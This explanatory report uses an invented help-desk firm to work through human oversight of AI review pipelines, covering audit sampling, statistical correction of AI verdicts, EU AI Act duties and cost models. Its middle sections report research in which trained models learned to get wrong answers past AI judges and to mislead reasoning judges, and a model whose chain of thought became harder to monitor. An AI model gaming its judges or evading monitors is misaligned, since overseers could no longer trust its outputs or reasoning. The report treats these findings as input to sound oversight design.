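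The help desk could still ask reviewers for a verdict before showing them the critic's note, so that the record shows when a note changes a right verdict to a wrong one. But reviewers know that every reply in the queue was flagged, so the firm would have to mix in some unflagged replies to make the first verdict independent. Warning reviewers that the AI can be wrong takes less work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such a warning made non-experts less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. A warning is unlikely to be enough by itself, since the participants who researched GPT-4's answers had received a similar one.

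A second reader can help a great deal or make matters worse, depending on how the firm combines the verdicts. If two reviewers each catch 60% of faults independently, and either can stop a reply, together they catch 84%. If half of each reviewer's misses are faults that neither can see, they catch only 75%. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, pooling labellers' judgments reduced misses under most conditions, but not in one study where 10% of items were targets, close to the 11% in the firm's queue. Individual labellers in that study already missed more than half the targets, so pooling reinforced the error. The firm should therefore let either reader stop a reply. It should keep second readings for the most serious cases, because reading the whole queue twice would take almost another 1,000 hours.

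Mackworth's finding about the first half hour is a plausible reason to rotate reviewers, but the evidence here doesn't establish how often they should change tasks. The firm could alternate an hour of review with an hour of answering customers without AI, which would also give reviewers practice in the work they judge. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular unassisted work for this reason. Alternating costs little if the help desk needs some human replies anyway.

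Reviewers should be able to stop automatic replies when the same fault keeps recurring. For example, a reviewer who corrects ten late refund promises in one morning should be able to suspend automatic refund replies until someone finds the cause. The argument for this is mainly practical, and no experiment described here measures its effect. It also depends on somebody noticing the pattern, which most of the physicians did not. The firm should therefore count corrections by type and alert a manager when any type rises sharply. Reviewers should not lose pay or miss a productivity target because they suspended replies.

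### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain despite technical safeguards. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret, override or disregard the system's outputs, and intervene. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this at every decision.

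*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) places Article 14 among the duties that fall mainly on the providers of high-risk systems. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, migration management and biometric identification. An online shop's help desk would probably not count as high-risk, but a similar pipeline that checked AI ratings of job applicants could.

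The EU postponed these duties in 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

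## Auditing the cases that no human sees

The invented firm's reviewers read only the replies that at least one model flagged. They never see the 300 faulty replies that all three models pass each month, so reviewing flagged replies more carefully won't reveal them. Confidence scores don't help either when the models share a weakness and all pass a faulty reply with high confidence.

Complaints reveal some of these faults, but customers rarely report a mistake in their favour. An audit sample gives every passed reply the same chance of a human check, however confident the models were. Errors that the models share therefore appear in the sample about as often as they do among all passed replies.

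### What three faults in 1,000 replies show

Suppose the firm draws 1,000 of the 85,000 passed replies at random, and its auditors find three faulty replies. The best estimate of the fault rate is 0.3%, or 255 faulty replies a month. But three is a small number, so another sample might easily have contained one or six.

The firm estimates how high the true fault rate could plausibly be by finding the rate at which a sample of 1,000 would contain three or fewer faults only 5% of the time. That rate is about 0.77%, or some 660 faulty replies a month. The same calculation in the other direction puts the lowest plausible rate at about 0.08%, or 70 faulty replies a month.

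The upper figure assumes that the auditors find every fault in the sample. If they catch 80%, as the firm's ordinary reviewers do, it rises to about 820 faulty replies. Their catch rate may well be lower here, because a fault that three models overlooked can be hard for a person to see too. At 50%, the upper figure is about 1,310. The firm can measure the auditors' catch rate with planted faults, which is cheaper than having an expert reread audited replies. Rereading 200 of them would reveal little about the catch rate, since they would probably contain no further fault.

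Auditors also raise false alarms. At the 3% rate assumed earlier for a human reviewer, they would wrongly flag about 30 of the 1,000 replies, ten times the number of real faults they found. An expert therefore has to confirm each fault before the firm counts it. Auditors who know that the panel passed a reply will expect to find nothing wrong, so the firm should mix the audit sample into the ordinary queue and hide the critic's notes at first.

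An audit of this size can miss rare faults, just as the sample used to measure reviewers can. Even a type of fault that affects 100 passed replies a month has a 31% chance of not appearing among the 1,000 audited.

### Sampling more heavily where mistakes cost more

The firm can improve those odds by auditing some kinds of reply more heavily. In the earlier breakdown, 4,250 of the passed replies concern warranties, and 3% of those are faulty. A uniform sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 warranty replies. The table below shows an audit that takes one warranty reply in ten and about one in 140 of the rest.

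| Passed replies (all figures invented) | Number | Audited | Faults found | Estimated faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranties | 4,250 | 425 | 13 | 130 |
| Everything else | 80,750 | 575 | 1 | 140 |
| Total | 85,000 | 1,000 | 14 | 270 |

The firm must weight each group by its size. If it applied the raw rate of 14 faults per 1,000 audited replies to the whole month, it would estimate 1,190 faults instead of 270. With weighting, the estimate of total faults is about as precise as one from a uniform sample, and the estimate for warranties is about three times as precise.

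Survey statisticians have a rule for dividing a sample. To estimate total damage as precisely as possible, the number of audits in each group should be proportional to

$$N_h\, c_h \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

where $N_h$ is the number of replies in group *h*, $c_h$ the cost of a fault there and $p_h$ the share that are faulty, which the firm can take from earlier audits. If every fault costs the same, about 16% of the audits should go to warranties. If a wrong warranty reply costs five times as much as any other, the share rises to about half.

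Auditors should sample some cases from every group, however safe the group looks. If they checked only the cases that the panel passed with doubt, they would leave out those it passed confidently, where the models' shared errors are hardest to find by other means.

### Correcting AI verdicts with a small human sample

A plain audit ignores the AI verdicts that the firm already has for every reply. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to use them without trusting them. The AI judges everything, people label a small random sample, and the sample shows how far the AI's average is from the truth. For a mean, such as the share of replies that are faulty, the estimate is

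$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_j) - Y_j\bigr)$$

Here *f* is the AI verdict (1 for faulty, 0 for sound). The first sum covers the *N* replies without a human label, and the second covers the *n* replies that also have a human label *Y*. The second term is called the rectifier.

Suppose the firm wants to know what share of all its drafts is faulty, including those the panel flags. The panel flags 15% of them. In a random sample of 2,000 drafts, the panel flags 300 but human reviewers find only 40 faulty, so the panel's rate is 13 percentage points too high. Subtracting 13 from 15 gives a corrected rate of 2%.

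The estimate is correct on average however bad the AI is, but it may still be imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where the two variances describe how much the AI's errors and its verdicts vary from one reply to the next. With the firm's panel, the interval is 2% plus or minus about 1.5 points. If the firm had ignored the panel and used only the 2,000 human labels, it would have been plus or minus 0.6 points. The panel raises so many false alarms that correcting for them adds more uncertainty than its verdicts remove.

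*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that avoids this problem by multiplying every AI verdict by a weight λ. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with the best λ it is at least as precise as one from human labels alone. For the firm's panel, the best λ is about 0.11, which makes the estimate from 2,000 human labels as precise as one from about 2,170 human labels without the AI verdicts.

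Another approach, used in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), builds a judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate into the estimate and allows both to differ between kinds of output. In the simplest version, the firm subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flag rate, then divides the result by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. With the panel's true rates of 85% and 13.6%, this gives a fault rate of 2%. If the firm believed the false-alarm rate was one point lower, it would get 3.3%. When faults are rare, any such correction is sensitive to small errors in the rates assumed for the judge.

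### Why the saving is at most half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much human labelling such corrections can save. If ρ is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the true ones, *n* human labels can become worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

and no other unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box does better with randomly chosen labels. They then showed that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge is right at least half the time but no more often than the model it is judging. In that case, AI verdicts at most double the value of the human labels. A firm that needed 2,000 labels would still need 1,000, however many AI verdicts it bought.

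This limit arises because, when a model is nearly always right, most of a weaker judge's objections are wrong. Measuring the judge's error rate then takes about as much human work as measuring the model's.

The firm's drafts are sound 98% of the time, and its panel agrees with the reference labels 86.4% of the time, so the limit applies. The any-flag panel is good for raising alarms but poor for measurement, because it increases the value of each human label by only about 8%, far below the theoretical 100%. To escape the limit, a judge would have to be wrong on fewer than 2% of replies. A judge that caught 85% of faults and wrongly flagged only 0.5% of sound replies would nearly triple the value of each human label.

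Dorner and colleagues also tested the limit on two public benchmarks, one of multiple-choice questions and one of chatbot conversations. The gain was often far smaller than a factor of two, and it stayed below that except when leading models judged a much weaker one. They note that larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The firm's lookup of delivery dates is an example, since comparing two dates takes no judgment.

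The panel's verdicts don't reduce the number of human checks needed to audit the 85,000 passed replies. The panel judged them all "sound", so its verdicts don't vary and can't correlate with the results of the human checks. Separating doubtful passes from confident ones helps only slightly, adding the equivalent of about two labels per 1,000. The audit therefore needs nearly its full number of human checks.

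### When the drafting model learns from the panel

So far the panel's decisions have not affected the drafting model, but the firm might start training the model on replies that the panel passed. Suppose the panel then flags 9,000 replies a month instead of 15,000. The drafts may have improved, so that only 1,000 are faulty and the panel passes 150 of those. Or the model may still produce 2,000 faulty replies, of which the panel now passes 1,100. The panel's pass rate is the same in both cases, but an audit sample of 1,000 passed replies would contain about two faulty ones in the first case and twelve in the second.

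Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, produced the second case in an experiment with school mathematics problems. A small Qwen model answered the problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou compared the final answers with a key that neither the judge nor the training used. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%.

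When Zhou rewarded the model for correct answers instead of for the judge's approval, and changed nothing else, its accuracy rose by three points and the judge's verdicts did not become inflated. Rewarding the model for the judge's approval had therefore caused the inflation.

Other judges also accepted the model's wrong answers more often after training. Zhou gave the answers to models from three developers and accepted an answer only if all three passed it, which is the invented firm's rule. This panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, averaged over three runs. In the run with the smallest effect, it accepted 55% after training. Using the whole panel's verdict as the training reward did not solve the problem.

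The original model had to answer in a format that left no room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. In the next table, the gap is the judge's pass rate minus the true accuracy. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers.

| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics without reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 91% |
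| Qwen3-8B, mathematics without reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

At a firm whose drafts are 98% sound, the gap could never exceed two percentage points, but those two points are its 2,000 faulty replies. If training taught the model to get all of them past the panel, 1,700 more faults a month would reach customers, and faulty drafts would still be too small a share of the total for the change to look alarming. The third row is also a warning, although it comes from a single run. The judge accepted more than half the wrong answers even though most answers were right.

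*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) similarly warns, based on its own experiments, that AI judges given only instructions and no examples are easy to exploit through reinforcement learning.

Zhou also found the effect without training, when a model produced several answers and a program kept the one the judge rated highest. The firm does something similar when it redrafts a rejected reply until the panel accepts it, which is another reason to limit the number of revisions.

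### A second AI judge as a safeguard

The obvious precaution is to keep a stronger model out of the training and use it to check the results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this arrangement on open-ended requests with no answer key. Liu, Yu and colleagues treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. They used its labels to train smaller judges, used those judges to train other models, and then had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

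When the judges scored immediately, the trained models' scores from their own judge kept rising, while their scores from the gold standard fell as training went on. The large model used as the gold standard had exposed the problem, as a reserve judge should. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the gold standard's scores were also very high, which looked like success.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the models had learned to mislead the judges, even though the researchers had already added a rule against such outputs to the judges' instructions. The outputs also deceived GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On a public creative writing test that GPT-4.1 judges, a small Llama model trained this way won about 90% of comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several leading models.

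The experiment included no systematic human scores, so it does not show how often people would have been deceived. But people had to read the outputs to discover the problem. The experiment also casts doubt on fixed tests of agreement. After training, the two kinds of judge agreed with the gold standard about equally well on ordinary answers but had very different effects on the models that learned from them.

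Zhou's experiments tested a more promising remedy, which was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was given. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%, whereas telling it to recompute the answer had no effect. A judge that has already committed to an answer can be misled only if it would have made the same mistake itself. Using this procedure as the training reward also prevented the inflation.

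The help desk could ask each judge to decide from the customer's message and the shop's rules whether she is due a refund, and only then compare that decision with the draft. The method still fails when the judge doesn't have the delivery date, and many replies contain no single decision to compare.

### Judges favour models like themselves

The panel can also favor a drafting model because it resembles the panel's own models. Job interviewers tend to prefer applicants with skills and traits like their own, which psychologists call affinity bias. Goel and colleagues looked for the same tendency in nine AI judges, which marked 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions as right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers measured how similar two models were by how often they made the same mistakes on multiple-choice versions of the questions, beyond what their accuracy would predict.

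The judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because capable models resemble capable judges and also deserve higher scores. Controlling for accuracy lowered it to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained statistically significant for all nine. In one case, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the larger one 51%.

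These are correlations, and Goel and colleagues did not test whether making a model more similar to a judge would raise its score. Still, a firm that compares two drafting models by the panel's pass rate may choose the one whose mistakes the panel shares. It should compare them by having people audit the same number of replies from each.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers can also check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If the model plans to cut corners, the plan may appear there. OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how well a monitor can predict the behaviour of interest from this reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, written before the company's current flagship model, reported that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully.

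OpenAI's account had changed by September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card reports a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with previous models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card's explanation that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

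OpenAI adds that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests in which the company instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that one safeguard has become weaker, not that the model misbehaves more. In OpenAI's overall tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions, and the company has seen no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary text.

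Training can damage this safeguard just as it damages a panel. If a grader rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, a model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Developers who want the chain of thought to stay informative therefore try to hide it from graders whose scores affect training.

That separation can fail by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses one such failure at OpenAI, where graders read chains of thought during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI published an analysis of the consequences, and the reviewer mostly agreed with it. The review also considers the evidence that the accident did not damage monitorability.

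The invented firm can apply the same separation. If the panel's verdicts train the drafting model, the panel should see only the finished reply, and a separate monitor that plays no part in training can read the reasoning. The firm still should not rely on this monitor. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not persist.

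### Noticing drift

Even when nobody trains anything, a pipeline's fault rate can drift as the shop's products, its customers' questions and the models change.

The firm can track some signs of drift at no cost, such as the share of replies on each topic and the share that each model flags. These figures show that something has changed but not whether it matters. If the flag rate falls from 15% to 12%, the drafts may be better or the judges may have become more lenient.

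To test the judges separately, the firm can keep a fixed set of 200 faulty and 2,000 sound replies that it never used to choose or instruct them. Running the panel on this set costs $66, so the firm can do it every week. If the panel catches 170 of the 200 faults one week and 140 the next, a judge has changed. But a steady score does not show that the panel is judging current replies well, because the fixed set contains none of this month's products or questions. The audit covers those because it uses this month's replies.

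Auditing about 33 replies a day gives earlier warning than auditing 1,000 on the last day of the month. The firm can also combine several months of audits to narrow its estimate. Ten faults in 3,000 replies over three months would give an upper bound of about 0.57% instead of 0.77%. But if the developer updated a judge halfway through, that figure would mix results from the old pipeline and the current one.

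### Failsafes and their triggers

The audit is useful only while its labels remain independent of the pipeline. Angelopoulos and colleagues require the AI's predictions to be independent of the labelled sample, because a judge tuned on those labels would look more accurate there than elsewhere, and the correction would be too small. The drafting model should not train on audit labels either. Zhou cites earlier research in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their human evaluators, so a model trained on the auditors' verdicts might learn which faults they overlook. Engineers can still read the faults and correct a rule or add a lookup, as long as the next audit uses fresh replies.

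People must also keep supplying the labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 items in one test, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. As the paper acknowledges, its agreement figures therefore mostly measure how well one model agrees with another. A firm that let an AI complete its audit labels to save money would have the same problem.

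The firm should hold in reserve at least one reviewer who takes no part in choosing the models, writing their instructions or training them. Given the results of Zhou and of Liu and colleagues, this should be a person or a check against outside records, not simply another language model. The reviewer is no longer independent if the firm keeps adjusting the pipeline until the reviewer approves of it. The firm should call in the reviewer when the panel's pass rate rises without a matching fall in the audited fault rate.

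The firm recalibrates after every change to the models or rules, but the work depends on what changed. It can run a new judge on the fixed test the same day. A new drafting model requires fresh labels, because it may make different kinds of mistakes. The firm can send it 5% of the messages at first, have people read all its replies, and let the panel release them only after the threshold has passed its test again.

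The firm must also decide in advance which audit result restores full human review, or managers will be tempted to explain away a bad month. Reading every passed reply pays for itself once about 0.5% of them are faulty. The next table shows how often different triggers would restore full review, based on a monthly audit of 1,000 replies and assuming that experts find every fault in the sample.

| Faults found that trigger action | Chance at 300 faults a month | Chance at 655 faults a month | Chance at 1,275 faults a month |
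|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 28% | 88% | over 99% |
| 7 or more | 7% | 65% | 99% |
| 10 or more | 0.4% | 25% | 93% |

The middle column shows the earlier example, in which a defective product raises the share of warranty questions. A trigger of ten faults would miss that change three months out of four, while a trigger of five would disrupt a healthy pipeline more than three times a year. The firm can use two triggers instead. At seven faults, it suspends automatic release for the affected kinds of reply and immediately audits 2,000 more replies. At ten, it restores human review of all replies.

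Six reviewers can read about 15,000 replies a month, so to restore full review the firm would need staff from other departments or would have to let most customers wait. Suspending automatic release for a single category is more practical, since reading all 4,250 warranty replies takes about 280 hours. The firm should also suspend automatic release if the audit stops, because auditors are easy to reassign in a busy month and their absence will not show up as a higher fault rate.

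Faulty replies keep going out until an audit finds the fault, so the firm should make their effects easy to undo. It can record which versions of the models and rules approved each reply, and wait three days before paying a refund. When an auditor finds a late refund, the firm can then search for similar promises and correct them before it pays, though some customers will be annoyed. It cannot take back advice that a customer has already followed, so replies about swelling batteries must still wait for a human.

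## Working out whether the pipeline saves money

The invented firm would pay people $400,000 a month to read every reply. Its models, reviewers and auditors cost $67,000 a month, but they let through 240 more faults, each of which costs $1,000.

### The full cost

To compare the two arrangements, the firm adds up what each one costs in a month:

$$T = M + R + A + U + mL + D$$

*M* is the cost of model calls, *R* the cost of human reviews, *A* the cost of audits and *U* the cost of calibration and upkeep. The pipeline misses *m* faults, and each costs *L*. *D* is the cost of delay and of any harm done when reviewers change sound replies. *R* already includes the time people spend reading false alarms, so the firm must not count it again in *D*.

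| Monthly figures (all invented) | Humans read everything | Pipeline, 80% caught | Pipeline, 60% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Human reviews | $400,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Audit of 1,000 passed replies | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total spent on checking | $400,000 | $67,000 | $67,000 |
| Missed faults | 400 | 640 | 980 |
| Damage at $1,000 each | $400,000 | $640,000 | $980,000 |
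| Full cost | $800,000 | $707,000 | $1,047,000 |

The pipeline gains $93,000 a month if reviewers catch 80% of the escalated faults. If tiredness or misplaced trust in the AI lowers that to 60%, it loses $247,000 a month.

The firm can also ask how expensive a missed fault must be before full human review becomes the cheaper choice. The pipeline saves $333,000 on checking and misses 240 more faults, so the break-even cost of a fault is

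$$L^{*} = \frac{400{,}000 - 67{,}000}{640 - 400} \approx 1{,}390$$

The pipeline is cheaper than full review if each missed fault costs less than about $1,390. At a 60% catch rate, the pipeline misses 580 more faults than full review does, and the break-even cost falls to about $574 per missed fault.

The table leaves out upkeep and delay. Calibration is the largest upkeep cost, because certifying a 0.5% fault limit means labelling 12,500 passed replies, which costs $50,000 at ordinary rates. If the firm does this every three months, spends $3,200 a month on reading planted faults and pays a part-time engineer $10,000 a month, upkeep comes to about $30,000 a month and the monthly gain falls to $63,000.

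Using models to watch for drift costs far less. *Who Drifted* (2026) runs a cheap judge on every reply, at about $0.0002 per call, and a strong judge on a sample, at about $0.0016 per call. For 100,000 replies with a 10% sample, that comes to about $35, compared with $156 for using the strong judge on every reply. Avoiding 31 human checks would save the firm more than that difference.

The pipeline causes less delay than full human review, because 15,000 replies wait for a person instead of 100,000. If each wait cost 50 cents in goodwill, the pipeline's gain would grow by $42,500. But a slow AI reviewer can delay a system that was already automatic. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) added a language model to a ransomware detector, and the model reviewed 31.1% of 12,439 test cases. The average decision time rose from 0.11 to 6.6 seconds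 and the analysis cost doubled, while F1 rose by only 0.0041. Ransomware can encrypt files during those seconds, so the extra review could do more harm than good.

### Which inputs matter

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were. A missed fault costs $1,000 unless the row gives another figure.

| Change (all figures invented) | Pipeline's monthly gain |
|---|---|
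| None | $93,000 |
| Model calls are free | $96,000 |
| Model calls cost ten times as much | $66,000 |
| The panel escalates twice as many replies but catches no more faults | $33,000 |
| The panel passes 400 faults instead of 300 | $13,000 |
| A missed fault costs $500 | $213,000 |
| A missed fault costs $2,000 | −$147,000 |
| A human check costs $2 | −$75,000 |
| Reviewers catch 60% of escalated faults | −$247,000 |
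| Reviewers catch 60% under both arrangements | $153,000 |

Model prices hardly matter, since they would have to rise from 3 cents to 96 cents per reply to eliminate the savings. A modest fall in the reviewers' catch rate would also eliminate them, because each percentage point is worth $17,000 a month and the pipeline loses money when the rate is below about 75%.

The last two rows differ by $400,000. The pipeline still saves money if reviewers catch 60% of faults whether they read everything or only flagged replies. It fails to save money only if they catch a smaller share when reading only flagged replies, so the firm must measure their catch rate under both arrangements.

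The pipeline saves less when human reviewers are paid less. The firm pays $4 for a four-minute check, or $60 an hour. If it paid $30 an hour, each avoided check would save only $2, which would not cover the cost of the extra faults. The pipeline saves money only if a human check costs more than about $2.89.

The cost of a missed fault depends partly on whose losses the firm counts. Suppose the $1,000 covers only the firm's own losses, and customers lose another $500 per missed fault. The firm would still record a gain of $93,000, but the firm and its customers together would be $27,000 worse off.

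### Current prices

Developers charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output). The table gives OpenAI's prices from late September 2026 and those in Anthropic's *Pricing* from mid-November 2026. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) treats a check that reads 3,000 tokens and writes 400 as typical. The last two columns show the cost of such a check, first without hidden reasoning and then with 4,000 tokens of it.

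| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One check | One check with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.05 | $0.25 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.04 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.02 | $0.10 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.01 | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.0005 | $0.0025 |
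| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.0005 | $0.0025 |

Three models priced like Sol or Sonnet would cost 3 cents per reply, the same as the invented panel. Jev charges only for input, according to *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026). Both OpenAI and Anthropic halve their prices for work that can wait, which suits a weekly test of the panel better than a reply to a customer. They also charge less for text that a model has recently processed. If 2,500 of the 3,000 input tokens are the same shop rules every time, a Sonnet check costs about half a cent once those rules are cached.

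These prices change quickly. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, lists an 80% cut for GPT-5.6 Luna on 30 July 2026. If the price of every model on the invented firm's panel fell by 80%, the firm would save $2,400 a month, as much as it would save by avoiding 600 human checks.

The hourly cost of human review depends on the expertise needed. *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) reused data from a study that had paid experienced freelance programmers $60 an hour. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) estimates that an hour spent reviewing a research proposal costs $54.90, and *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) assumes $90 an hour for checking suspected security holes. Medical specialists can cost several times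 as much.

### Why the price per call misleads

A model with a lower listed price can cost more to use. *Switchcraft* (2026) found that Qwen-3.5-9B cost 29% more per query than GPT-5-nano, even though its output price was lower and its input price was the same. Qwen split the same text into about twice as many tokens and wrote longer answers. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites research in which the model with the lower listed price cost more to use in about a third of 336 comparisons.

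A more expensive model can also cost less per task than its listed prices suggest. Astra's listed prices are twice those of Claude Opus 5, but in one condition of *DuoCook* (2026), a benchmark of planning and teamwork in a cooking game, Astra cost only 17% more per episode ($5.41 against $4.61). OpenAI argues that customers should look at Astra's cost per task because it needs fewer tokens and retries. OpenAI has an interest in justifying Astra's high prices, but the *DuoCook* results fit its argument.

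Hidden reasoning makes the bill harder to predict, because developers charge for it as output. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), which tested models on marking conversations, Gemini 3 Flash used 716 reasoning tokens at its medium setting and 417 at its high one, so the medium setting cost more ($2.81 per 1,000 calls, compared with $1.91). Accuracy was nearly the same. With GPT-5.4, more reasoning added cost without a matching gain in accuracy.

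Long or repeated critiques multiply these costs. The refund repair described earlier took five calls. Suppose the first call reads 3,000 tokens, each call writes 400, and each later call reads the original 3,000 plus everything written so far. The five calls then read 19,000 tokens and write 2,000, which costs about 6 cents on Sonnet 5.5, six times the price of a single check. If each call also uses 4,000 tokens for reasoning, the total rises to 26 cents on Sonnet 5.5 and $1.29 on Astra.

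If the firm replaced the panel with the Astra version on every reply, and it caught the same faults, the model bill would be $129,000 a month and the pipeline would lose $33,000. Running the Astra version only on the 15,000 flagged replies would add about $19,000 to the present bill. Model prices therefore matter little only if the firm limits how many replies get long reviews.

### Savings in hours and savings after errors

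The pipeline cuts the hypothetical firm's human reading hours by 84%, counting the hours spent on the audit, but cuts its full cost by only 12%. Published figures usually describe the saving in reading hours.

The penetration-testing paper gives a formula for return on investment that counts only the human time saved and the model's fees. In its hypothetical example, a model settles 70% of 50 suspected security holes, saving $525 of human work for $0.02. The formula leaves out the cost of mistakes, and a single real hole that the model dismissed could cost far more than $525. The study of research proposals likewise compares only the cost of producing the rankings, which it finds is 346 to 823 times as high for human reviewers as for a model.

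Ahmed and colleagues measured human effort and checked whether agreement suffered. They applied six models to ten annotation tasks from earlier studies, such as judging whether a summary of code was accurate. They then replaced one human rating per item with GPT-4's and tested whether agreement among the raters changed by a statistically significant amount. On seven tasks, GPT-4 could replace one human rating on every item without such a change. On the other three, it could do so only for the 50% to 60% of items on which it was most confident.

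Replacing one human rating per item with a model's saved between 9% and 33% of the total human effort. The saving depends largely on how many people rated each item, because replacing one of three ratings saves 33% and one of eleven saves 9%. The task with eleven raters had only 40 items, so a real loss of agreement could have gone unnoticed.

The other raters are a safeguard that most review pipelines lack. Two or more people may outvote GPT-4 if its rating is wrong, but nobody checks a reply that the invented panel passes. On one task, deciding whether a code change had fixed a warning, the leading models' agreement with people averaged only 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.80 between the two people. Ahmed and colleagues consider it risky to replace all the humans, and warn that replacing more than one can inflate agreement because models agree with one another more than people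 do.

*The Human Side of ML Engineering* (Azamnouri, Le and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which a model cut evaluation time by 96%. But the paper's own classification of job advertisements used a model as a third annotator beside two people, which can improve the labels but does not remove either person's work.

### What happened when one company wrote code twice as fast

AI review can spread through a company without reducing the human workload. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study that followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed.

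By April 2026, the average developer made 2.09 times as many submissions as in early 2025. Researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.46, but the exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it.

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
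|---|---|---|
| Changes with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Changes with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Claude Code spending per developer per month | $42 (July 2025) | $856 |

The number of changes at the company grew 3.1 times while its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of changes per reviewer about doubled. If the shares in the table apply to the same period, people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, and about nine times as many had no human review. AI review therefore let the company avoid hiring the extra reviewers it would have needed to keep human coverage at 89%, but it didn't save human hours overall.

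The company accepted about the same share of changes, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, so quality did not visibly collapse. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. Without the number and cost of missed faults, nobody can tell whether the company saved money. The spending on Claude Code shows that model bills are not always small, although most of that money went on writing code rather than reviewing it.

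AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to completion than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, though they went through no more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), however, cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds. Either way, a firm that measures only how fast AI produces work will overlook the extra burden on reviewers.

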